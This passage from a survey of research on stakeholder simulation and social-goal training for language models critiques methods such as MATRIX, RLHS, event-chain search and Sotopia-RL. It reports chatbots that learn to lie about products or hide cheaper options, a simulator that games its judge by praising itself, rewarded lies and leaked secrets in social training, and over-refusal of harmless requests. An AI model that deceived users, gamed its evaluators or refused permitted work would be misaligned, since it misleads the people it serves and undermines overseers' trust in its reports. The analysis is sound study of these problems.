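| $\lambda$ | $\xi$ must be below | Lowest $P$ that the assumptions allow, with 12 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
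| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

### How much the assumptions carry

The last column does not come from the paper, but it follows from the first two assumptions in one step. Since no $p_i$ exceeds $P$, stable generation implies $P \leq e^{\lambda n} P^n$, and therefore

$$P \geq e^{-\lambda n/(n-1)}$$

The theorem mostly restates its assumptions. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and twelve critiques, they already imply that MATRIX succeeds at least 90% of the time, without any reference to Constitutional AI. MATRIX therefore beats any method that succeeds less often, whether or not that method uses a fixed critique.

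A small $\lambda$ also requires each critique to work often. If each of twelve critiques works half the time and all of them together work 90% of the time, which would be a good result for MATRIX, then $\lambda$ must be at least 0.68. The theorem then covers only fixed critiques that succeed on at most about 9% of attempts at every question.

Collective advantage has to hold for every question and every critique, but the evidence Pang and colleagues cite is average win rates that rise with the number of interactions. The assumption is plausible because twelve comments contain more information than one. However, a model can also get worse when it receives more comments, especially if some resemble the one about the arrested robber. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) saw something similar in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, when they had GPT-4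 write messages based on pieces of advice. In a pilot with one scenario, quality dropped sharply at three pieces of advice, because GPT-4 tried to fit them all in and the messages became long and disjointed.

Another difficulty is that $\xi$ is defined as a maximum over all questions, including harmless ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, a revision based on almost any critique will be harmless and helpful, so $\xi$ is close to 1 and the condition fails for any realistic $\lambda$. Restricting the theorem to harmful questions would help, but perhaps not enough. Bai and colleagues found on inspection that the first revision in Constitutional AI almost always removed most of the harmful content. Their model was larger and better trained than the ones Pang and colleagues used, but that success rate is far above 0.48.

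The proof also assumes that the number of interactions goes to infinity and that they are independent draws. In practice, the simulated scenes stop at twelve interactions, and each event depends on earlier ones. Even if events were independent and each had a one-in-twenty chance of exposing the decisive harm, a scene of twelve would not expose it more than half the time.

The most serious problem is that the theorem does not describe Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, as in the wifi example, people write only the principles, and the model writes a new critique for each answer. Both methods therefore produce critiques for the case at hand, but Constitutional AI bases them on a general principle, while the other method bases them on a story about what happened to the people involved. The theorem does not show which works better. Pang and colleagues did run the real Constitutional AI procedure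 in their experiments, with four rounds of critique and revision, so their case against it depends on those results.

Better critiques may also matter less than the theorem suggests. When Bai and colleagues had models revise their answers without writing a critique first, small models did worse, but large ones showed no noticeable difference. Their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were still an improvement. If this holds more widely, scenes should help small models most, and large ones mainly with harms that are hard to see from the question.

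### Imagining the stakeholders without a scene

Some related methods use only prompts, with no modulator and no training. They help to show which parts of a simulation do the work.

*Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) gives a model six prompts before it judges whether someone acted wrongly. The model identifies the people with a stake in the situation, examines the main character's motives, and imagines all the consequences. It then puts itself in each person's place and estimates how strongly the action affects them. Finally, it considers the best and worst outcomes and their likelihood, and summarizes. The name refers to the idea that people decide more responsibly when they bear the consequences, which the model only simulates.

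Sel and colleagues describe the goal with a formula that also fits MATRIX quite well:

$$F(q) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim h(q,a)}\big[\mathrm{Agg}\big(u_1(x), \ldots, u_k(x)\big)\big]$$

For a question $q$, the model should choose the action $a$ with the highest expected value of $\mathrm{Agg}(u_1(x),\dots,u_n(x))$ over $h(q,a)$, the range of scenarios $x$ that it imagines after that action. Here $u_i(x)$ is how well person $i$ fares in a scenario, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines these into one value. The model never calculates any of this, but writing out the formula makes clear that the prompts don't specify $\mathrm{Agg}$. Sel and colleagues mention two ways to combine people's interests, which are protecting whoever is worst off, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, and the solution that the mathematician John Nash gave for bargaining. These can lead to different decisions, and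 neither their prompts nor those in MATRIX choose between them, so the model has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain by whatever standard it already has.

They also prove a bound on the error of such estimates. Imagining more scenarios reduces the error from a small sample, but it cannot correct a model that is wrong about what would happen. The MATRIX theorem has no term for this second error.

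On Moral Scenarios, a multiple-choice test about characters in two short, unrelated stories, the six prompts raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 42% to 71% and GPT-4's from 78% to 86%. These models are long out of date, and agreement with an answer key is a narrow test of moral judgment, so the comparisons between versions of the method are more informative. Taking each person's perspective and assessing the risks contributed most. When Sel and colleagues put all the questions into a single prompt, accuracy fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, possibly because the model failed to give usable answers.

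The largest category of error, at 31%, was excessive caution, where the model overestimated the chance of a bad outcome. Accuracy was 62% when the model considered only the worst case, 65% when it considered only the best case, and 71% when it considered both. This matters for MATRIX because its modulator checks only for harm.

### When the simulated audience is wrong

Liu, Yen and colleagues used simulated people to choose between messages. Their method, Explore-Generate-Simulate, starts with a situation and a goal, such as a customer haggling over a vase. GPT-4 produces three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one, then writes 30 candidate messages, each based on one or two of them. It also invents the people who matter for the goal and gives each a weight. It then simulates each person's reactions to compare the messages in pairs. The method selects the message with the most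 wins, weighted by person.

For eight situations, 652 people in Britain rated the messages from 0 to 10. The chosen messages averaged 6.42, compared with 5.60 for messages GPT-4 wrote directly and 5.88 for messages it wrote after reasoning step by step. The published averages of 6.44, 5.50 and 5.89 include the haggling scenario twice. According to the paper's text, the method beat direct answers in all eight situations, but the published scores show that it did so in six.

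The study also compares the message picked by the simulated audience with the average of all the candidates, which Pang and colleagues did not do. This separates the value of the audience's judgment from the value of having many drafts. The audience's choice was better than average in five situations. In the other three, haggling and two about dating, picking a message at random would have done slightly better. The simulated audience's preferences matched those of the human raters 78% of the time at best. In the dating situations they matched 41% and 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

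In the haggling scenario, GPT-4 favoured messages that offered to promote the seller's work on social media in return for a discount. People rated messages with this offer 5.56 on average and messages without it 6.20. A model trained on the simulated seller's reactions would have learned to make the offer.

MATRIX invents its characters in much the same way and never compares their reactions with those of real people. This hardly matters for bank robbery, since nearly everyone reacts to it alike. But a model often predicts people's reactions badly on the questions where it most needs their input.

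### Stakeholder simulation since MATRIX

Later in 2024, the group behind MATRIX reused the name for a different simulator, described in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (Tang, Pang and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,000 agents, based on anonymised profiles of real users of X (formerly Twitter), that pursue life goals in groups of up to ten. Their activities supply ideas for realistic questions, such as one from an IT manager taking a data science course. An already aligned model, usually Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers these questions without the agents reacting to a draft, so the values in the answers come from that model's earlier training rather than from the simulation.

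*Beyond Reactive Safety* is closer to the original idea. Sun and colleagues have a model predict chains of events, and they found that the predictions helped less on one safety dataset when the model was GPT-4o mini, possibly because its training already covered such consequences. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) has simulated stakeholders, such as a software engineer, discuss the risks of an AI system, each hearing only from its neighbours in a network. The discussion is meant to give people ideas, not to train a model.

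The best evidence on recent models comes from *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), which gives the example of a city council considering whether to close two blocks to cars. A model that reasons step by step tends to pick a side quickly and overlook delivery drivers, disabled people who need access to the kerb, and emergency services. *Narration-of-Thought* instead uses a single five-part prompt, in which the model describes the protagonist, lists everyone with a stake, follows each option at least two steps ahead for each of them, states what is uncertain, and only then decides.

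They tested the five-part prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models named at most one affected party in 15% to 31% of answers. With the five-part prompt, that fell to about 1% or less, partly because the prompt tells the model to list the parties. A control prompt with a similar length limit, which asked for every relevant perspective and an account of the uncertainty, reduced the figure to between 0% and 3%. Three of the four models still named more parties with the five-part prompt than with the control. But leaving out the protagonist made no difference, so the instructions to list people and consequences seem to matter more than the story around them.

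Cooper and Velásquez counted the parties and the expressions of doubt in each answer but did not have people judge the advice, so these results don't show that the decisions were better. With the prompt, GPT-5.4 nano refused more unsafe requests (68% instead of 51%), but also more harmless requests that merely look dangerous (24% instead of 14%). The other three models showed no significant change.

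In a second experiment, three agents played the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party. Plain debate produced full agreement in only 6% of cases. Cooper and Velásquez then had a moderator combine the agents' objections into one proposal, which each agent could only accept or reject. This vote took place in 82 of 100 debates, and all three agents accepted the proposal in 78 of them. The four rejections all came from roles whose interests the proposal harmed, such as a future pedestrian in a scenario about self-driving cars. A single model played all three parties in each debate, which may have made agreement easier. Cooper and Velásquez caution that the agreement "is not stakeholder consent".

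## How far ahead can simulated consequences reach?

Scenes in MATRIX last at most twelve actions, and the harm in them tends to follow directly from the advice. But many bad answers cause harm later. For example, a shopper can leave a conversation satisfied and find out at home that the new television lacks a feature they needed. Two methods from 2025 therefore judge answers by simulated later effects. One simulates a purchase and the buyer's opinion of it afterwards, and the other searches for chains of events that advice could set off in society.

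### Judging advice after the purchase

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) addresses a weakness of ordinary preference training. People who rate a chatbot's advice right after a conversation have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not it meets them.

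The main experiments take place in a simulated shop with three products. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and otherwise wants the lowest price. Only the chatbot can see the table of features, and some of its entries are unspecified. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

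Suppose that none of three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot admits this, and the customer leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest set has it, and the customer is now 95% sure of that. Straight after the conversation, the purchase seems to be worth

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$$

The lie gets the better rating, although its real value is −1. In general, the two kinds of feedback measure

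$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\big[U(s)\big]$$

where $U(s)$ is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$. The first average uses $b$, the customer's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can manipulate. The second uses $w$, the beliefs of a world model, which simulates what happens next. If the world model never sees the conversation, the chatbot can't raise its score by misleading it.

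The researchers argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. That removes a reason for the chatbot to deceive, but a world model that wrongly expects a certain product to satisfy people would still train the chatbot to recommend it.

Llama 3.1 70B played the customer during training, simulated the outcome and chose between conversations from two shops. Smaller Llama models learned from 10,000 of these choices. Llama 2 7B, trained with a reward model on immediate feedback, reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the 7B model simulated the outcomes itself.

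The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten of these scenarios. Half dealt with a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate feedback, and half with one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

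| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The problem is easy to miss because, as the first row shows, a shop that surveyed customers at the end of each chat would have found the two chatbots equally good.

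The participants shopped to meet assigned requirements and did not spend their own money. Both chatbots were trained on a model's judgments, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI feedback, although the researchers call the first one RLHF. To check the simulated customer, they had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and Llama's judgment matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but a model that matches the majority 75% of the time would match all ten about once in eighteen attempts.

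An evaluator using hindsight can also judge only what the simulation reveals. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable models at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable choice. The customer got the right racks and never learned about the cheaper model, so they had no reason to regret the purchase. In a version called oracle hindsight, the evaluator sees the facts about all the products and would therefore see the omission.

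### Searching for chains of events

In the shop, the outcome is one step away and a table of features determines it, but most advice can't be checked against such a table. Sun and colleagues try to look further ahead by searching, much as a chess program does, for bad situations that could develop from an answer. They rely on language models having learned from huge numbers of news articles and books which events tend to follow others.

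One of their examples is a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The leader of an engineering team asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The model's draft explains how to build it. The method then goes through these steps:

1. *Search.* An event model lists what could follow from the advice, then what could follow from each of those events, and so on. The search is breadth-first, meaning that it finishes one level before it starts the next, so near consequences come before remote ones. Each event gets a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time frame (days, months or years). The search stops at a set depth, or when every event on a level is unlikely. In the example, one chain runs from an investigation by regulators to a public outcry and eventually to greater trust in transparent emissions controls.
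2. *Selection of events.* The program ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps those at the top.
3. *Choice of groups.* For each remaining event, a model names groups that it would help or harm, such as small business owners or rural communities, and estimates how strongly.
4. *Feedback.* The event model describes the concerns and experiences of the most affected groups.
5. *Revision.* The original model reads this feedback with a summary of the most critical events, and rewrites its draft. The new answer advises the engineer against the plan.
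6. *Training.* The revised answers become the preferred halves of DPO pairs, so the finished model needs no search. Sun and colleagues used 12,000 prompts for this.

The groups in the simulation only comment on events that the model has already predicted. Unlike in MATRIX, nobody acts or reacts to anyone else. The search can also take a lot of computation. If every event leads to three others, five levels contain 363 events.

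Sun and colleagues left out names and dates so that the model could not simply recall the scandal. But software that cheats on emissions tests is so distinctive that a model could recognise the case anyway, which would make the outcome much easier to predict than that of an unknown case.

### Where the search helped

To test foresight directly, Sun and colleagues collected 100 prompts about topics such as education, workplaces and relationships. None is openly harmful, but some could lead to harm if the user followed the answer. The event search improved accuracy at identifying those that could by more than 20%. The labels may favour the method because a language model first generated possible long-term consequences for each prompt. Annotators then checked these chains of consequences and decided on the label, also using their own knowledge.

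In the other tests, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. The table gives wins and losses for the event search, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model and competing method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without training* | | | |
| Vicuna 13B, step-by-step reasoning | 95 / 1 | 83 / 9 | 61 / 28 |
| Vicuna 13B, best of several answers | 95 / 2 | 77 / 13 | 52 / 31 |
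| Vicuna 13B, debate between models | 92 / 2 | 76 / 14 | 54 / 25 |
| GPT-4o mini, step-by-step reasoning | 99 / 1 | 71 / 23 | 55 / 41 |
| GPT-4o mini, best of several answers | 99 / 0 | 62 / 18 | 52 / 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, debate between models | 99 / 0 | 61 / 18 | 50 / 39 |
| *After training* | | | |
| Vicuna, training on answers revised through debate | 33 / 6 | 57 / 11 | 36 / 21 |
| Vicuna, RLAIF | 33 / 3 | 72 / 6 | 42 / 17 |

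The paper's headline figure, an average win rate above 70%, comes from the tests without training, in which the model ran a search for every question. After training, the average win rates were 42% and 49%. Most of the drop came from ties, and the trained model still won a large majority of the comparisons that had a winner.

WildGuardMix was the hardest benchmark because many of its prompts hide a harmful request in a long story. Sun and colleagues think the story distracts the event model from the real request. With GPT-4o mini, the method won 50 of 100 comparisons and lost 39, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gains were on AdvBench, where looking years ahead matters least because the requests are short and blatantly harmful.

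### How errors build up along a chain

A prediction several steps ahead depends on every step before it. If each step is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a chain of $n$ steps is right throughout with probability $p^n$. For five steps that are each right 80% of the time, this gives

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Even a fairly good event model would therefore make at least one mistake in two out of three such chains. At 80% accuracy per step, chains of up to three steps are more likely right than wrong. The limit rises to six steps at 90% and thirteen at 95%.

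Real errors are rarely independent. If the event model predicts events perfectly on 80% of topics and always fails on the rest, 80% of its chains are right, however long they are. But if errors rarely fall in the same chain, a small error rate at each step spoils more chains than the formula predicts.

Sun and colleagues did not report how often the event model got a single step right, but they classified the errors they found. In 72% of them, an event did not plausibly follow from the one before. Only 1% were factual errors.

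Each likelihood label assumes that all the earlier events have happened, so an event at the end of a chain can be labeled "high" and still be improbable overall. If the program ranks events by these labels without multiplying the likelihoods along the chain, disasters late in the chain look more likely than they are. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not properly model uncertainty.

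A wide search adds to the problem. Five levels with three branches each produce 243 chains. If each chain has an independent 1% chance of ending in an implausible disaster, 91% of searches will contain at least one, and its severity will push it up the ranking. This does little damage if the user wants help with a robbery, since the model should refuse anyway. But it may make the model needlessly cautious about an ordinary question on a career or a local policy.

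A short simulation has the opposite fault of leaving things out. *RLHS* includes a proof that the effects beyond the horizon matter less and less as the simulation gets longer. If it covers $N$ steps, the estimated difference between two chatbots' utilities is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible at one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty, on a scale where total utility can reach 10. But the proof takes the simulated steps to be correct. A chain of fifty steps that are each right 95% of the time is right throughout only 8% of the time. The best horizon is therefore a compromise, and it is short wherever prediction is hard.

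### Does the simulator need values of its own?

Sun and colleagues see it as an advantage that the event model "doesn't need to be aligned", since it predicts what will happen and does not judge whether an answer is safe. This is plausible, because a model that would help with fraud can still predict that regulators will investigate it. In MATRIX, a model without safety training played all the roles and still produced useful criticism. The claim is most convincing for the shop in *RLHS*, where the customer's requirement is the standard and the simulator only has to determine whether the product meets it.

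The event model also rates severity, which requires a view of what is bad and for whom. Ranking the events means weighing a likely nuisance against an unlikely catastrophe. The choice of groups determines whose concerns reach the model that revises the answer. Sun and colleagues mention Medicare Part D, an American programme from 2006 that was meant to make medicines affordable for older people but created barriers for those on low incomes. The programme looks good in a simulation that includes older people in general, but may look worse in one that also includes poor patients, even if both simulations predict the same events with perfect accuracy.

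A list of events doesn't determine which groups to consult, or whether to include people abroad, future generations or animals. Without explicit instructions, an event model will choose according to patterns it learned in training. Bias in this choice is hard to notice because it appears as a group missing from a list rather than a stated opinion.

The experiments did not test the claim, because GPT-4o mini, a commercial model with alignment training, predicted the events throughout. A proper test would replace it with an equally capable model without that training, and compare the groups each model selects and the answers that result.

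A later experiment suggests that forecasts, which have to leave most things out, work better when they are trained for their intended use as well as for accuracy. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast an AI agent's next steps and then judge whether they were safe. When they rewarded forecasts only for matching what happened, attacks succeeded in 19.5% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 7.5% when they also rewarded forecasts for helping the safety judgment.

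Accuracy is also hard to reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to simulate the environments that agents work in. The simulator learned to get favorable judgments by praising itself, so the developers added a rule-based check that the judge could not influence.

### From foreseeing harm to avoiding it

A correct prediction does not guarantee a better answer. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user who plans to rob a shop asks how long his cousin should wait in the car. The simulation reasonably included the police and local residents among those who would suffer. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider but also recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

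Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, found a similar gap in models with safety training. They may refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, yet answer a harmful question in innocent wording. Wu and colleagues wrote 600 requests that combine alarming or mild wording with harmful or harmless outcomes, and tested twelve open models on them. Most models handled one kind of mismatch between wording and outcome well and the other badly. Llama 3 8B answered 18% of the harmful requests in mild wording, but refused 65% of the harmless ones in alarming wording. Gemma 3 12B answered 69% of the former and refused 18% of the latter.

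Qwen2.5 7B encoded whether a request's outcome was harmful, but did not use this information consistently. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using only requests whose wording matched their outcome. On mismatched requests, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless outcomes almost perfectly using the middle layers, but less well using the later layers, closer to the output.

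They then fine-tuned the model on 4,000 answers that reason about consequences and compared this with fine-tuning on two other kinds of safety data built from the same questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Safe answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| General reasoning about safety | 19.5% | 55.0% |
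| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |

Training on reasoning about consequences beat training on general safety reasoning by less than three percentage points in each column. It also doubled refusals of harmless requests compared with the untrained model. Wu and colleagues write that their data reduces such refusals, but in this test it did so only relative to the other safety data. On a separate benchmark of harmless questions with alarming words, the model answered 71%, up from 66% before training.

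*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that also process images, using 455 harmless-sounding questions with pictures that reveal a hidden danger. A typical question might be about heating a tent, with a photo of a charcoal grill inside it. GPT-5.1, since replaced by stronger models, missed the danger in 34.5% of cases, but in only 1.5% when the researchers rewrote the questions to show malicious intent. A written safety policy for the type of risk reduced its failures on the original questions to 7.7%, so here, too, the model had relevant information that it hadn't used.

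Wen and colleagues trained two smaller models to behave as if they had such a policy in front of them. For each token $a_t$ of an answer, they computed

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, C) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which compares the token's probability with and without the policy $C$, given the question, the picture and the answer so far, $s_t$. If the word "ventilation" becomes ten times as probable with the policy, its $r_t$ is about 2.3. A reward model scores the whole answer, and the values of $r_t$ determine how much credit or blame each token receives. The rest of the method follows GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which reinforces those attempts at a task that score above the group's average.

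After this training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B missed 7.3% of the dangers, down from 82.6%, and Qwen3-VL 4B missed 5.7%, down from 67.5%. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark, since about a quarter of the training examples came from the process that had produced it. The method doesn't simulate events. People wrote down what to watch for, and the model was trained to apply it unprompted, so the values are in a text that anyone can inspect.

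Agents that work for weeks face the consequences of their own decisions, and the strongest models of late 2026 still handle these poorly. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had 16 leading models buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Fixed rules, not a language model, determined the effects; for example, customers who received too little ordered less in the following weeks. Only three models earned more on average than a simple buying rule that never changed. Nine of the models faced such customers in 323 runs. In 21.4% of these runs, they wrote down that their own short deliveries had caused the drop in orders, and in only 3.7% they also protected all their customers within three days of noticing.

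Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8 27B, by having it take over from recorded situations late in the quarter. It tried each situation four times, and the training reinforced attempts that earned more than the original run. On a business it had not seen, the model stopped protecting customers an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times before training. It recognised the effects of empty shelves no more often than before, so the training had changed its behaviour but not its understanding. Profit rose by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, the gain could be chance. The model kept customers supplied partly through emergency purchases at two and a half times the usual price, spending $11,868 per quarter on them compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190.

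## What does a model learn from conversations in which each side has a goal?

The methods covered so far train a model to answer a user's question. Other methods have the model play a character in a conversation who wants something, such as a lower price, an apology or company on a trip, and who has to deal with another character's wishes. These methods aim to teach social skill, the ability to achieve things by talking to people. A model can have this skill without having good values, since the same skill is useful for deceiving people.

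### Imitating conversations that went well

SOTOPIA-π, by Wang and colleagues, builds on SOTOPIA, an earlier test environment with 90 social tasks and 40 characters. Each task has a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one task, Samuel, a 29-year-old software developer, wants Mia, a 50-year-old school principal, to join him on a weekend trip. He knows parts of her profile but not her goal. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, take some other action, do nothing or leave.

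The training has three steps:

1. *New tasks.* GPT-4 reads a short prompt from an existing dataset, such as "Being mad at my friend", and writes a scenario with two goals. Wang and colleagues generated 462 tasks this way, without checking them by hand.
2. *Imitation.* GPT-4 plays both characters in 100 tasks, with ten different pairs of characters for each. It then rates from 0 to 10 how far each character reached its goal. The program keeps the two best conversations per character in every task, and others in which both characters did reasonably well. Mistral 7B learns by SFT to write each turn of these conversations, given what the character knew at that point.
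3. *Self-training.* The new model plays both characters itself. GPT-4 rates the results, and the model trains on the top fifth for each task.

In one printed example of a training turn, from the trip scene, Mia has declined because of commitments she can't get out of and has suggested another weekend. Samuel replies that he totally understands, then argues that they could share the costs, that a bigger group is more fun, and that she won't regret it. His reply is friendly and persistent, and it may well work, but the goal score doesn't measure whether he should have accepted her refusal.

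### GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings

Wang and colleagues tested the models on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest tasks, with GPT-3.5 playing the other character. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the same 28 conversations per model for goal completion.

| Model | Rating by GPT-4 | Rating by people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-training only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
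| After imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After imitation and self-training | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

After training, the small model scored almost as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 did the rating. Human raters also saw an improvement, but it was only a little over half as large, and they still rated GPT-4 almost a point higher. The correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings of individual conversations was 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 for the fully trained one.

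This pattern probably arose because GPT-4 consistently overrates some recognisable feature, which the model learned to produce. Random errors in GPT-4's ratings would not produce the pattern, because they would average out in new conversations. Wang and colleagues did not identify the feature.

The human ratings are imprecise because they cover only 28 conversations per model. The difference between the trained model and GPT-4 could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and even the improvement over the untrained model fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). GPT-4's ratings also depended on the sample. In a larger set of 140 conversations on the hard tasks, GPT-4 rated the trained model 5.34 and itself 5.92.

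### Did the model become pushier?

Human ratings suggest that a model trained only on reaching its goals does not learn to do so at the other side's expense. GPT-3.5, playing the other character, reached its own goal better opposite the trained model (5.55) than opposite the untrained one (2.98) or GPT-4 (3.64). It also did better than the trained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two sides were more likely to reach an agreement that satisfied both. The trained model may also have given in more easily than GPT-4 did.

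In another test, one character wants to injure a third person and the other wants to prevent it. Each model played the would-be attacker nine times. Mistral stuck to the plan every time, as did the versions trained only by imitation or only by self-training. Imitation alone also doubled the number of toxic words. The version trained with both stuck to the plan in four of nine conversations, the same as GPT-4, and used far fewer toxic words than the untrained model.

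Wang and colleagues were surprised that a model could become safer without safety training. But this was one task, and the training signal discourages the safer behaviour. An attacker who drops the plan has failed to reach its goal, so a judge who follows the definition of goal completion should give it a low score. If the training tasks had included many goals like this one, selecting conversations by this score would have favoured the violent characters.

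### Which remark made the difference?

SOTOPIA-π keeps or discards whole conversations, so a clumsy remark in a successful conversation becomes a model to imitate, and a good one in a failed conversation is lost. *Sotopia-RL* tries to fix this by having GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every remark contributed to the outcome. If $G$ is the score of the whole conversation and $A_t$ the importance of remark $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for that remark is

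$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

The researchers compared this direct method with three alternatives. Suppose Samuel's conversation with Mia scores 8, and GPT-4o rates the importance of each of his four remarks from 0 to 3. The remarks and ratings are invented, but the last row gives the real goal scores on the hard tasks after training with each method.

| Samuel's remark | Importance | Same reward for all | Most important remark only | Score divided up | Direct |
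|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about her week | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers to pay for fuel | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Falsely claims that her best friend is coming | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Says goodbye | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Goal score after training* | | 5.61 | 6.64 | 6.74 | 7.21 |

The starting model, already trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, scored 6.76. Only the direct method improved on that score, and giving all remarks the same reward made the model clearly worse.

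Training needs a reward as soon as the model has written a remark, before the conversation has ended. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict GPT-4o's ratings from the conversation up to that point, and then used it to train the main model, Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO. GPT-4o had seen how the conversation ended when it gave those ratings, and this mattered a lot. When it rated each remark without knowing what came next, the final model scored 6.69, compared with 7.81 for the full method.

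This way of assigning credit measures a remark's influence rather than its merit. The prompt tells GPT-4o to consider how important a remark was, "not the quality of the utterance itself". Samuel's lie earns a substantial reward because it helped to persuade Mia. To explain why social tasks are harder to score than mathematics, the paper gives a similar example of a misleading claim that secures a better deal, but its solution still rewards the claim.

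### Rewarding more than the goal

The full method scores each remark on progress towards the goal, the relationship between the characters, and what the speaker learns, then averages the three rewards. The researchers think remarks that build rapport or keep the conversation going deserve credit even if they don't advance the goal directly.

Training on the goal alone gave a goal score of 7.21, and training on the relationship alone gave 7.24, so in GPT-4o's judgment, being friendly evidently achieved the goal as well as pursuing it directly. Training on all three rewards together gave 7.81. Adding a fourth reward for how believable the character was lowered the score to 6.30, and doubling the weight of the goal lowered it to 7.05, below the score for training on the goal alone. These erratic results suggest that scores vary a good deal between training runs, and that the success of equal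 weights may have been partly luck.

To check whether the model was gaming the reward, the researchers also had five language models judge the conversations. All five rated the full method 0.56 to 0.90 points above training on the goal alone, but people rated it only 0.09 points higher, at 5.89 compared with 5.80. The agreement among the five models rules out a quirk of GPT-4o, but they may share preferences that people don't have. One possibility is a preference for longer remarks, since the average remark grew from 37 words after imitation to 77 after the full training. The gap between GPT-4o's average rating and people's also widened again, from 1.43 points for SOTOPIA-π to 1.92 for this model. However, their ratings of individual conversations were more closely correlated, at 0.87 compared with 0.67.

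SOTOPIA measures whether a model keeps secrets and obeys social rules, but the training rewarded neither. On a scale from −10 to 0, the score for secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61 across all tasks, and to −1.31 when the goal counted double. The model may have learned that confiding in people wins them over. The score for social rules hardly changed with equal weights.

Later work has refined how credit is assigned. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each contribution with the average difference it makes when combined with the others. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) has one model play every participant and rewards each participant at the end on all seven of SOTOPIA's criteria, including secrets and social rules. *SocialRL* (2026) addresses the tension between pursuing a goal and maintaining a relationship. It outperforms other training methods for open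 models, though commercial models remain stronger in several settings.

Scores can be usefully compared only within a single experiment, because they depend on who plays the other character and who judges. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), for example, reports a goal score of 3.00 for *Sotopia-RL* on the hard tasks, less than half the original figure.

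### Rewards that need no judge

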